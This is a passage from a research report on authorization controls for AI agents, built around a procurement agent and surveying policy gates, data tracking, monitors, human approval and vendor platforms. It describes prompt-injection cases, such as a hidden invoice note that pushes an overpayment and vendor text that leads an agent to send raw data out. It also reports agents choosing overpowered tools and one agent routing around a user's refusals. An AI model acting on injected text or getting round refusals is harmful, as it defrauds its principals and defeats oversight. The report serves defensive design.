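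Suppose the manufacturer's policy has three rules. The agent may read only the contract that the purchase order names, it may not pay more than the contract price, and the gate refuses anything that no rule permits. The agent then makes three requests, and a hidden note in an invoice prompts the last one:

| | Request A: search all contracts for the supplier's name | Request B: approve €4,180 | Request C: approve €4,900 |
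|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | procurement-agent-01, for Anna Weber | procurement-agent-01, for Anna Weber | procurement-agent-01, for Anna Weber |
| Task | Pay one invoice | Pay one invoice | Pay one invoice |
| Source of the input | Supplier's name, from the invoice | Amount, from the invoice | Amount, from the invoice |
| History | Agent has read the invoice | Agent has read the invoice and contract | Agent has read the invoice, hidden note and contract |
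| Result of the rules | Purchase order names one contract | Contract price is €4,180 | Contract price is €4,180 |
| Decision | Narrow to that contract | Allow | Refuse and alert the purchasing department |

The gate can block request C without detecting prompt injection, as long as it looks up the contract price itself instead of relying on the agent for it.

Refusing request C may be too strict, because suppliers do raise their prices. The company could send it to a person instead, but people approve a surprising number of requests they should refuse.

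### Fixed rules

The simplest policy uses lists of actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which the gate first blocks anything on a deny list, then allows low-risk actions on an allow list, and sends everything else to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

Companies then have to match these rules to hundreds of tools with technical names. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy between the agent and its tools to do this. A language model labels what each tool can do, such as spend money or delete something, based on the tool's name, description and input format. The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. When several rules match a call, the proxy applies the strictest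 one, and it prompts the user about any tool it can't label with confidence.

Yan simulated "never" rules on 120 tools that people had labelled. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should have let through. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The proxy labels tools, not individual calls, so it treats requests B and C the same.

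Progent, an earlier system, applies rules to a tool's inputs as well as to the tool itself. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran it on MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool descriptions. With a Qwen model, Progent reduced successful attacks from 33% to 9%, but the refusal rate rose from under 1% to 46%. A plain allow list reduced attacks to 0.7% and refused 2.5% of the time, and it also beat Progent on both measures with the other two models. These researchers were promoting a rival system, and results like this depend heavily on who writes the rules for the test, but the comparison still shows that more elaborate rules aren't always better.

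How well a rule works also depends on where it is enforced. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), an operating system's kernel enforces the list of allowed functions, so nothing the model writes can override it. Each agent runs in a compartment with channels only to the functions its task needs. The paper tests this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated settings such as a bank account, then scores whether the attack succeeds and whether the agent completes the user's task. Each list of functions came from the benchmark's own reference solution. That is a fair way to test the kernel, but a company has no such solutions for its agents' work.

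Some systems check an agent's actions against the rules only after they happen. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li and colleagues present AEGIS, a monitor for supercomputers that gives each agent a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. Software on each machine watches the agent's calls to the operating system and reports every second. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack about half a second after they began. In a controlled test, however, it caught one kind only when using a list of known injection patterns, which is off by default. In a worst-case test, monitoring slowed file reads by 28%.

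AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions, but with so few actions tested, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. By the time it detected the attacks, the agents had sent out 50 to 519 bytes, which is a negligible amount of research data but enough to contain a password.

### Permissions worked out from the task

A fixed list of permissions has to cover an agent's most demanding task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan instead has a small language model read each task's description and predict which of 15 permissions it needs. The agent receives a permission only if the model predicts it and the department's role allows it. A final set of rules removes dangerous pairs of permissions.

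Noyan trained the model on 500 invented office tasks and tested it on another 100. Each permission is worth one to three points depending on its risk, and all 15 total 31 points. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of those points, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. An average of 4.9 points remained per task, of which about 0.5 came from permissions the task didn't need.

However, 23% of tasks lost a permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this below 10%, and no version met both that limit and a standard for precision. At that rate, 92 of the manufacturer's invoices would stall each month, although they are much more alike than the test tasks and should be easier to predict. Noyan ran no attacks and didn't measure the delay, but the model has to run only once per task.

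The rules about pairs are like a ban on any agent both changing bank details and approving payments. When Noyan applied them to everything a department was allowed to do, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both actions in a forbidden pair. Noyan suggests enforcing the rules while the agent works, refusing one action in a pair only if the agent has already taken the other. That should remove nearly all unnecessary refusals, but Noyan hasn't tested it.

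### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, another earlier system, separates the agent's plan from the data it reads and restricts what outside data can influence. For example, text in an invoice might supply an amount, but it shouldn't add a step to the plan. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several systems with related aims, including FIDES, which labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether an untrusted source has influenced a sensitive input.

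PACE, a newer system from October 2026, handles each call in four stages:

1. It freezes the call, matches each input to its source and lists the effects the call would have.
2. It runs two checks. The path check looks for a route by which secret or untrusted data could reach a harmful effect. The effect check compares each effect with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the agent reads can add to them.
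3. It lets the call through, changes it or blocks it.
4. It records what happened and where any new data came from.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. The table gives the AgentDojo results, with the share of attacks that succeeded in the most effective group of attacks, followed by the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
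|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48% attacks, 63% tasks | 0.3% attacks, 35% tasks | 0% attacks, 60% tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% attacks, 76% tasks | 28% attacks, 60% tasks | 5% attacks, 75% tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% attacks, 74% tasks | 36% attacks, 57% tasks | 8% attacks, 72% tasks |

Defences need to be measured on both attack success and task completion. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, with two of the three models, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. PACE reduced legitimate task completion by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks. Its worst result against attacks was on a version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where 31% of attacks succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 51% without a defence.

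A breakdown of 1,167 cases with the Qwen model casts some doubt on how much the tracking adds. The effect check alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 37% to zero, while completed tasks fell from 77% to 65%. The path check alone also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 14% of its tasks. So most of the useful protection seems to come from comparing actions with what the user authorised. On the AgentDyn cases in this breakdown, the full system cut completed tasks from 67% to 33%, so companies could lose far more than three points.

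PACE also has two versions, and its formal guarantees apply fully only to the stricter one, which nobody has tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. If Weber has authorised the agent to pay the invoices due, up to €60,000 in total, the €4,900 payment in request C is within her authority, so the effect check might approve it. An automated search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, but all 30 targets were outside the user's authority.

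### Warnings along a chain of agents

Agent-ZTA, from Khan and Syed, deals with a credential that stays valid after something has gone wrong elsewhere. In the manufacturer's chain of intake, checking and payment agents, the system would handle a request by the payment agent in six steps:

1. It verifies the agent and the chain of delegation behind it.
2. It refuses anything outside the delegated permissions.
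3. It looks up which earlier agents matter for this action. The intake agent might matter for approving a payment but not for reading one.
4. It fetches the latest security reports on those agents, on the payment agent and on this invoice. If a required report is missing or out of date, it refuses.
5. It applies whatever restrictions the policy attaches to those reports.
6. It lets the call through only if every test has passed, and it starts again for the next call.

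The rule is an intersection:

allowed now = delegated permissions ∩ actions allowed for this piece of work ∩ actions allowed by the agents' current state

A report that the intake agent has been compromised can therefore stop the payment agent from approving anything, even though the payment agent's own credential is fine. If the payment agent reads suspicious text, the system can also put all work on that invoice, including the intake agent's, into a "jail" mode that permits little more than reading. Work on other invoices continues normally.

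Agent-ZTA doesn't detect attacks, so another system has to report them. It is only a design, with worked examples but no measurements. Khan and Syed accept that someone would need to compare it with an ordinary policy engine that receives the same reports.

### A language model as the judge

Despite its similar name, Agentic-ZTA is nearly the opposite kind of system. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, put language models in place of the policy engine. A coordinating agent sends each request to specialists. Those for identity, certificates and threats can refuse on their own. If they all approve, other specialists look at matters such as the state of the device. Each specialist gives a trust score *s* between 0 and 1 and a confidence *c*, and the coordinator takes a weighted average:

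trust = sum of (*c* × *s*) ÷ sum of *c*

It allows the request if the result reaches a threshold, which is 0.85 in one example.

The test used 160 invented requests on a simulated battlefield network. The system should have refused 80 and allowed 80, but it wrongly allowed 3 and wrongly refused 5. The rows of the published results table add up to 78 and 82, apparently because two entries are swapped. A decision took 46 seconds when a specialist refused early and 134 seconds when a request went through both rounds. Ordinary if-then rules for the same policies made no mistakes and took less than a millisecond.

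At 134 seconds per call, the procurement agent would wait nearly 16 minutes for approval of the seven calls for one invoice. Faster hardware would shorten the wait. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the requests had clear-cut features, such as a valid or invalid certificate, for which rules already existed. Roy and colleagues argue that models can respond to new threats without waiting for someone to write a rule. That may be true, but the test only covered policies already written as rules, and for those a company should use the rules.

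A model may be more useful for choosing which calls a person should review. In an experiment by Yan, a model reviewed 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. It flagged all 7 that went beyond the user's request, but also 3 of the 11 that the user's tasks required.

### Resources that the agent acquires

Some calls give an agent new ways to act, such as an account, an API key or a rented server. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a gate can check such a purchase correctly and still miss the excess access that comes with it. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on a read-only server for a task. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential.

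They propose a second decision after the gate approves the purchase. A broker holds the new credential where the agent can't use it, finds out from the provider what the credential actually permits, and checks whether everything the agent would now hold fits within the task's limits. The agent can use the resource only after passing this check, and only through the broker. This also covers cases that a budget would miss, such as an agent that is allowed one helper but signs up for four free ones under different names. A refund doesn't solve the problem, since the credential may still work afterward.

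The system accepted all 20 legitimate event sequences in the main test and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorised container. Zhu and Wang specified these cases in advance, so the results show that the software follows its design, but they are little evidence of how it would handle attacks that nobody anticipated. The approach also needs providers to report accurately what a credential can do.

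The procurement agent doesn't acquire resources, so this last design wouldn't affect request C. The others would treat it very differently:

| Design | Would it stop request C? |
|---|---|
| Rules about kinds of tool | No, because the agent may approve payments |
| Rules about inputs | Yes, if somebody has written the rule about the contract price |
| Permissions from the task | No, because the task is to pay an invoice |
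| Tracking data | The strict version of PACE probably would, but it might also block request B, whose amount comes from an invoice too |
| Warnings along a chain | Only if another system has already reported a problem |
| Language model as judge | Perhaps, if it sees the contract price and the hidden note doesn't persuade it |

### Who writes the policy, and who states the task?

The rule about the contract price works best here, but somebody has to think of it. *Five Primitives* argues that no vendor can list in advance every action that customers' agents will attempt. Its system therefore refuses any undefined action and shows it to an administrator, who can define it for next time. This is a sensible way to build a policy, but the agent fails at some legitimate tasks in the meantime. The agent also stops working whenever the decision service is down. These delays are tolerable for the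 manufacturer, whose invoices can usually wait a day, but not for an agent that responds to security alerts.

Software can write some of the policy from a description of the task, but that description then has to be trustworthy. Noyan acknowledges that the permission model will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with the description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise warns that a manipulated prompt can request broader permissions than the user intended, and that descriptions written in good faith can be ambiguous.

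If Weber writes "pay the invoices due on 12 November", the task gives no reason to let the agent change bank details. But if the manufacturer's software generates the task from the supplier's email, and that email asks the company to update the supplier's bank details and then pay, the supplier has chosen the agent's permissions. The task should therefore come from an employee or the company's own records.

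Even a genuine instruction can be mistaken. If a fraudster phones Weber and convinces her that the supplier has a new bank account, she may tell the agent to change the details. A system that compares the agent's actions with her intent will find that they match.

Even a good estimate of the permissions a task needs can be less useful because agents don't try to manage with little access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. A gate that granted only the minimum permissions would have refused those calls, even though the agent could have done the task with a weaker tool. The paper suggests letting the agent consider privilege when it plans, so that it picks the weaker tool from the start.

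### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the manufacturer's business. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. It is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

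The problem is visible only in the file's history, so the monitor records which data went into each file. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. The totals also come from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent made a file as well as what data it used. It classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown, and the gate blocks violations and unknown actions.

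Tests of the gate used two small models on email, document and procurement tasks, with 120 malicious and 120 legitimate runs for each model. The gate reduced the malicious runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. It also reduced completed legitimate runs from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. Each check took about 24 milliseconds.

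The gate works best with complete records. With them, the monitor detected 86% of multi-step violations, compared with 20% when it had no memory of earlier steps. When some records were missing, it detected 64%, and the share of legitimate runs that the agent completed fell from 83% to 77% because the gate blocked more unknowns. Missing records are probably normal for a company whose agents work inside other companies' products.

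### What people do when an agent asks

Many designs send the difficult cases to a person. Hossain and colleagues also tested how well that works, with 80 volunteers who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
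| The exact inputs as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since after adjustment the last screen could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse than the one before it. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The volunteers saw six unsafe requests in twenty minutes, and a clerk who sees one in a thousand requests would probably be less alert.

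People may do no better if they set rules in advance. In the experiment by Yan, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised the assistant with the 18 actions. One group decided on every action and blocked 60% of the excessive ones. Another decided only on actions the model had flagged and blocked 54%. The third wrote rules first and blocked 40%. The rule writers mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time.

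It isn't clear why this group approved so much. People who had chosen "never" for a kind of action received no requests about it, so only more permissive people answered them. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. The second group's result is easier to interpret. People in that group approved 46% of the excessive actions, even though the model had flagged all of them.

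These experiments were too short to tire anyone out, so they show poor judgement more than fatigue. The evidence on fatigue comes from people who use agents at work and is less rigorous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

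*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that learned its rules from past approvals could therefore allow actions that people approved only because they were tired or rushed. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the refusals still applied. A refusal should therefore block the result, such as paying a supplier more than the contract price, whichever tool the agent tries next.

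The manufacturer can avoid most of this by rarely asking Weber for approval. At 33 seconds each, approving every tool call would take her about 26 hours a month, while ten requests about price disputes and changes of bank details would take less than six minutes. She could spend longer on those. The gate could require her to phone the supplier on a number already on file and enter the price they agree on, instead of just clicking "approve". This would prevent her from approving by reflex, and the check couldn't be completed through hidden text in an invoice.

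## Who can enforce controls inside a platform the customer does not run?

To hold a payment until Anna Weber has phoned the supplier, the manufacturer needs a control between the agent's request and the payment. If the finance vendor's built-in agent makes the payment, only the vendor can add that control. NIST acknowledged this limit in its 2020 standard, but a customer still has to find out where its vendors will let it place controls.

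### How providers and customers divide the work

Cloud providers call their division of security work "shared responsibility". Roughly, the provider secures the machines and software it runs, and the customer looks after its own data, accounts and settings. When the provider runs more, the customer has less to secure but can change less. On a rented server, the manufacturer can install any gate it wants. In a SaaS product, it can choose who has access and which of the vendor's settings are on, but it usually can't add a step before a payment.

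The same division applies to agents. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, Google gives each agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews it automatically. The customer grants the agent's permissions and must also remove them, because deleting the agent leaves them in place. Leftover grants are mostly clutter, since a replacement agent gets a new identity that can't use them. Excess permissions on a live agent are a bigger problem. Google would still renew the certificate of a procurement agent that could edit all 6,000 contracts, so limiting that access is up to the customer.

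Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agent runs on one platform and acts in another. Suppose the manufacturer moves the procurement agent to Google's platform and keeps its contract store with another vendor. Google can check whether the agent may call the contract store, and the other vendor can check whether the agent's credential permits reading contracts. The manufacturer, not either vendor, is responsible for checking that the contract belongs to the invoice, but it runs neither of the platforms where that check could happen.

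Credentials can also lose some protection when an agent connects to another platform. Google ties access tokens for its own services to the agent's certificate, so a thief can't use a copied token elsewhere. For an outside service, the agent may need an ordinary API key, which Google can store in a vault. A copied key would work from anywhere unless the contract store restricted the network addresses it accepts, as Okta did for its Drift connection.

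### Four places for a control

| Position | What it can check | What gets around it | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own policy engine | Any action inside the product, if the provider has built the check | Actions in other products | The provider, with settings for the customer |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Calls that pass through it, and their inputs if it can read the format | Direct calls, and whatever a service does after the call arrives | The customer, or a cloud provider for the customer |
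| Identity provider | Which agent wants access to which service, and whether the agent looks compromised | Keys that other services issue, and tokens already in use | A vendor such as Microsoft or Okta, under the customer's rules |
| Agent's host | Prompts, planned tool calls and their results | Agents that run elsewhere or don't support the monitor | Whoever runs the machine |

The finance product would be the best place to stop a €4,900 payment when the contract price is €4,180, because every payment goes through it, whether a person or an agent requests it. Many finance products can already match invoices against purchase orders, so the manufacturer should look for that setting before buying any security product for agents.

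A provider can also let a customer's own system help decide whether an agent's action goes ahead. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a connected monitor can block an action the agent has planned, such as sending an email that shares too much. When Microsoft announced the public preview, customers could connect Microsoft Defender, another vendor's monitor or one they had built. Setting up Defender for this requires several administrators to cooperate, according to Microsoft's *Real-time agent protection during runtime*.

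This seems the most promising arrangement for SaaS, because the customer has input on each action without running the platform. Before relying on it, a customer should find out whether the agent goes ahead when the monitor doesn't respond.

A gateway suits an agent whose tools belong to several vendors. The gateway described in Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* blocks outgoing connections unless a policy permits them. It carries all ordinary web traffic, but it can extract details such as the tool's name only from MCP requests. The conditions described in Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview* cover details such as the tool's name and whether the tool is read-only, so they wouldn't distinguish an amount of €4,180 from one of €4,900.

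To compare the amounts, the manufacturer could connect its own decision engine to the gateway or write a plain-language rule for Google's policy engine, which uses a language model to interpret such rules. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes rules that validate a tool's inputs, so AWS's gateway may fit this case better.

Engineers can bypass a gateway by giving the agent a key to call a service directly. To prevent this, Google Cloud lets administrators restrict agents on its managed services to approved gateways. But no gateway can control what happens after a call reaches the service. For example, if the procurement agent asks the contract store's own agent to settle a price dispute, the gateway handles that one permitted call but cannot control what the contract store's agent does next.

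An identity provider issues the tokens that agents use to reach other services. It can block a compromised agent at every service that relies on those tokens, which no single SaaS vendor can do. But it makes its decision when the agent requests access, not when the agent approves a payment, so it would have no basis for blocking the €4,900 payment.

Software on the agent's host is more likely to find the hidden note in the invoice. Microsoft's *AI agent runtime protection overview* explains that Defender can scan the user's prompt, each planned tool call and each result for prompt injection. The agent must have "hooks", points where outside software can inspect its work. Defender discovers more than 20 kinds of agent on employees' computers, but blocking initially covered only two, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. A customer also can't install anything on the machines that run a SaaS vendor's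 built-in agent.

### What the large platforms offer in late 2026

Vendors call a product "generally available" when they support it for normal business use. A preview may change or have limited support.

| Product | Agents it covers | Does it block? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents with an Entra identity, wherever they run | Yes, when an agent requests access | Generally available |
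| Microsoft Agent 365 | Registered agents from Microsoft and its partners | Only some tool calls, otherwise it reports | Generally available, with parts in preview |
| Copilot Studio's runtime check | Agents built with Copilot Studio | Yes, before a tool call runs | Announced as a preview |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Agents built with any framework, if their calls use its gateway | Yes, on each call | Generally available |
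| Google Cloud's Agent Identity and Agent Gateway | Mainly agents on Google's managed services | Yes, except in a test mode that only logs | Access policies generally available, wider coverage in preview |

A vendor may list an agent in its console without being able to stop it. When Microsoft (2026) made Agent 365 generally available on 1 May, it added a preview that finds agents on AWS and Google Cloud. At launch, the preview could only list these agents, and Microsoft planned to add controls to start, stop or delete them later.

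Whether a registered agent's actions can be blocked depends on how the agent reaches its tools. Agents that only include Microsoft's developer kit get detection and alerts, while those that use its tool gateway can have an action blocked, according to devicebase's *(Preview) Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026). Trent notes in a guide to the settings that the protection does not cover agents with unsupported tools. A manager who sees an agent in the Agent 365 registry could easily overestimate the company's control over it.

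Microsoft's Entra Agent ID reaches further across vendors, letting customers give an Entra identity to agents built on AWS or on n8n, an automation tool. Microsoft has also added templates that transfer an agent to a new sponsor when the old one leaves, so the agent isn't left without an owner.

AWS opened AgentCore to agents built with any framework or model in October 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2025), but its policy engine did not become generally available until March 2026. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) describes a later addition to the policy engine that can block prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information at the gateway.

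On Google Cloud, coverage depends on where an agent runs. An agent on Cloud Run, a service for running programs without managing servers, can have an agent identity, but the gateway's main list of supported environments includes only Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record two extensions in November: a preview for Google's Kubernetes service, which runs programs across groups of machines, and a limited preview for Kubernetes on AWS, Azure and companies' own hardware.

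If the procurement agent ran on AWS and the manufacturer used Microsoft for its logins, the manufacturer might use Entra to identify the agent, Agent 365 to list it and AgentCore to block its calls. None of these products would add a check inside the finance product.

### How a revocation reaches other services

Suppose the manufacturer learns that someone has stolen one of the agent's tokens. Disabling the agent at the identity provider stops it from getting new tokens there, but the finance product may accept the stolen one until it expires, so the identity provider needs a way to warn the finance vendor.

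The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for such warnings. OpenID Foundation (2025) approved its final version in September 2025, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines events such as "session revoked". A revocation could travel like this:

1. An administrator disables the agent at the identity provider.
2. The identity provider creates a signed message that names the agent and the event.
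3. It sends the message to the finance vendor immediately, or the vendor collects it the next time it checks for messages.
4. The vendor verifies the signature and finds the matching account in its own system.
5. The vendor ends the session and refuses the token.

The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* refers to "human or robotic users", so the standard isn't limited to people. But two vendors can both comply with the draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) and still be unable to pass on a revocation. Under the draft, a product need support only one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials, or devices that start or stop meeting company rules. An identity provider that reports only revoked sessions and a finance product that accepts only device changes would both comply. The draft also sets no deadline for acting on a message.

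Darimont's *Introduction to the Shared Signals Framework* lists 15 adopters, including Google, Okta and Apple but not Microsoft, AWS or Salesforce. The list comes mostly from a survey at an event in January 2025, so it may miss later adopters.

Microsoft has a similar feature for its own services, called continuous access evaluation. For software identities, it works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. It doesn't cover managed identities, which are accounts that Azure maintains for programs. To use it in Dataverse, a database for business applications, customers must first contact Microsoft, following the procedure in Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*.

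Where continuous access evaluation works, it cuts off a disabled application within minutes, while a normal token takes 60 to 90 minutes to expire, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026). However, tokens in sessions that use the feature can last up to 28 hours (Microsoft, *Continuous access evaluation*).

The table shows how many calls a thief could make after the company disables the agent. It assumes that the thief has a newly issued token and makes one call every two seconds, and that a service which receives a warning acts on it after five minutes:

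calls = seconds until the token stops working ÷ 2

| Token lifetime | Warning works | Warning fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 150 | 2,700 |
| 28 hours | 150 | 50,400 |

Long-lived tokens are therefore reasonable only if warnings are very reliable. With these numbers, if more than about 1 in 20 warnings fail, a 28-hour token with warnings allows more calls on average than a 90-minute token without them.

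There is little public evidence on how often warnings fail. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) summarises a single series of tests by Fabian Bader, covering 15 scenarios on Microsoft Graph. Some ordinary tokens stopped working before they expired when he disabled or deleted the user's account. This is mildly encouraging, because disabling the account is the obvious response to a theft.

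Fast revocation helps only after somebody notices the theft. The export of Cloudflare's support cases took three minutes, so even revocation that took five minutes would have been too slow.

### Relying on one vendor

Constellation Research's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generally available* describes AWS, Google, Salesforce and others competing to provide platforms for agents, while several more companies hope to become the "management layer". A customer can avoid much of the integration work by buying identity, gateway and monitoring from one of them, but that vendor can then change the terms.

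On 1 July 2026, Microsoft moved its security features for Copilot Studio and Foundry agents into Agent 365. It warned that customers without an eligible licence would lose discovery and threat detection for these agents. Existing Agent 365 rules set to "Block" would also stop blocking until administrators recreated them in a new menu. That menu only became available the same day, so even customers who had prepared may have had a short gap in blocking. Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026) reports that by August, customers also needed an Agent 365 licence to apply Conditional Access, Entra's rules for refusing access, to agents.

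A company that missed the July notice could have kept believing its rules worked. A daily test would reveal such a lapse quickly. For example, the manufacturer could have a test agent attempt a harmless call that the rules forbid, and alert an administrator if the call succeeds.

A customer can also run its own gateway. agentgateway's *Google Cloud* explains how to install one on Google's infrastructure. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs the agents too. The platform gives each running agent its own certificate and keeps passwords and keys away from the program that drives the model. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company behind Agyn, and they compare it with rival platforms using a checklist of features, without testing them.

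Self-hosting the agent platform makes the customer less dependent on its vendor, but it doesn't let the customer enforce controls inside the finance product. Agyn also needs a Kubernetes cluster, which is a lot for a small company to maintain for one agent that pays invoices.

Staff time may be a bigger problem for such a company than licences. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month on its own, and each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents needs a licence. That is $3,600 a year for 20 people, plus any other Microsoft licences they need. But somebody has to register the agents, write and test the rules, and read notices like the one about July, and a 20-person company probably has nobody assigned to do this.

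Such a company could start with controls in products it already has. It could turn on purchase-order matching and ask its bank to require a second person's approval for any payment to a new account. The payment has to go through the bank whichever platform the agent runs on, and an agent with no access to the bank's approval system can't give that second approval.

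## Do governments and standards bodies want zero trust extended or replaced?

So far governments have mostly offered advice instead of requiring vendors to build controls into their products that customers can't add themselves. Nearly all of this advice would extend zero trust. The main exception is a recommendation to keep agents away from anything risky or sensitive, which is closer to a ban.

### The Five Eyes guidance

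The fullest official position is guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries and that CISA announced in May 2026. The agencies want organisations to handle agent security within "established cyber security frameworks", not as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and so face many of the same threats as other IT. They also recommend aligning agent controls with "common Zero Trust principles" and NIST's zero trust standard.

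Yet they also write that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. Both statements can be true if the principles stay the same but are applied differently. For example, least privilege applies to both Anna Weber and the procurement agent. A yearly review of permissions might be enough for Weber, but the agent makes 33,600 calls between reviews.

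The agencies' recommendations are mostly stricter versions of controls that companies already use for staff:

| Principle | Common practice for staff | Recommendation for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Know who is asking | A login with a second proof of identity | A "distinct principal" with its own keys, and no access for any agent or key missing from a trusted registry |
| Least privilege | A role that somebody reviews now and then | Access to the exact resources needed, which ends with the subtask |
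| Check requests | A check at login and sometimes later | A central policy decision on each request, with fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call |
| Separation of duties | One person enters a payment and another approves it | Separate agents for separate functions, with a person's approval as well when the stakes are high |

The advice on privilege isn't entirely consistent. The agencies also recommend role-based permissions, but a ready-made role gave the procurement agent editing rights it didn't need. The two recommendations can work together if the role sets the maximum access and the task determines how much of that access the agent receives.

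In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to files. A malicious insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. Checking the insider's permissions too would have stopped this, though it wouldn't catch an overcharged invoice. The agencies also recommend checking that a system has interpreted intent correctly before it acts, but they don't say how.

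A SaaS customer usually can't set up the central policy decision point itself. The agencies address this advice to both vendors and operators but don't specify which should run the decision point when they are different companies. Before signing a contract, a customer could at least ask the vendor who will run it.

### A partial ban

The agencies also advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the procurement agent and any agent that searches an executive's mailbox. The agencies suggest that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it with an agent.

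This is similar to the Shadow IT literature's exception for critical processes. The advice restricts kinds of work rather than products, so it would apply equally to a vendor's built-in agent and one an employee made.

But much of the guidance would be unnecessary if everyone followed this advice. For example, the agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and both agreement among several agents and a person's approval for high-stakes ones. They also acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies probably mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks, and that the other measures are for those that go further. Their conclusion supports this reading, as it recommends deploying agents in stages and valuing reversibility and containment above efficiency until standards mature.

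They don't specify when an organisation may move on to riskier work, or exactly what counts as low-risk. They recommend rating actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so two companies could reasonably rate the same task differently.

A bank payment is often hard to reverse. The manufacturer could follow the spirit of the advice by letting the agent prepare payments and having Weber release them. At 33 seconds for each of the 400 monthly invoices, she would spend less than four hours a month on this. She would still miss some bad payments, so the automatic comparison with the purchase order would remain useful. The agent would also still read confidential contracts, which hardly counts as non-sensitive work.

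The guidance is broadly consistent, but the agencies advise against using agents for sensitive work, which suggests they don't think existing frameworks can make agents safe enough for it yet.

### NIST's plans and their progress

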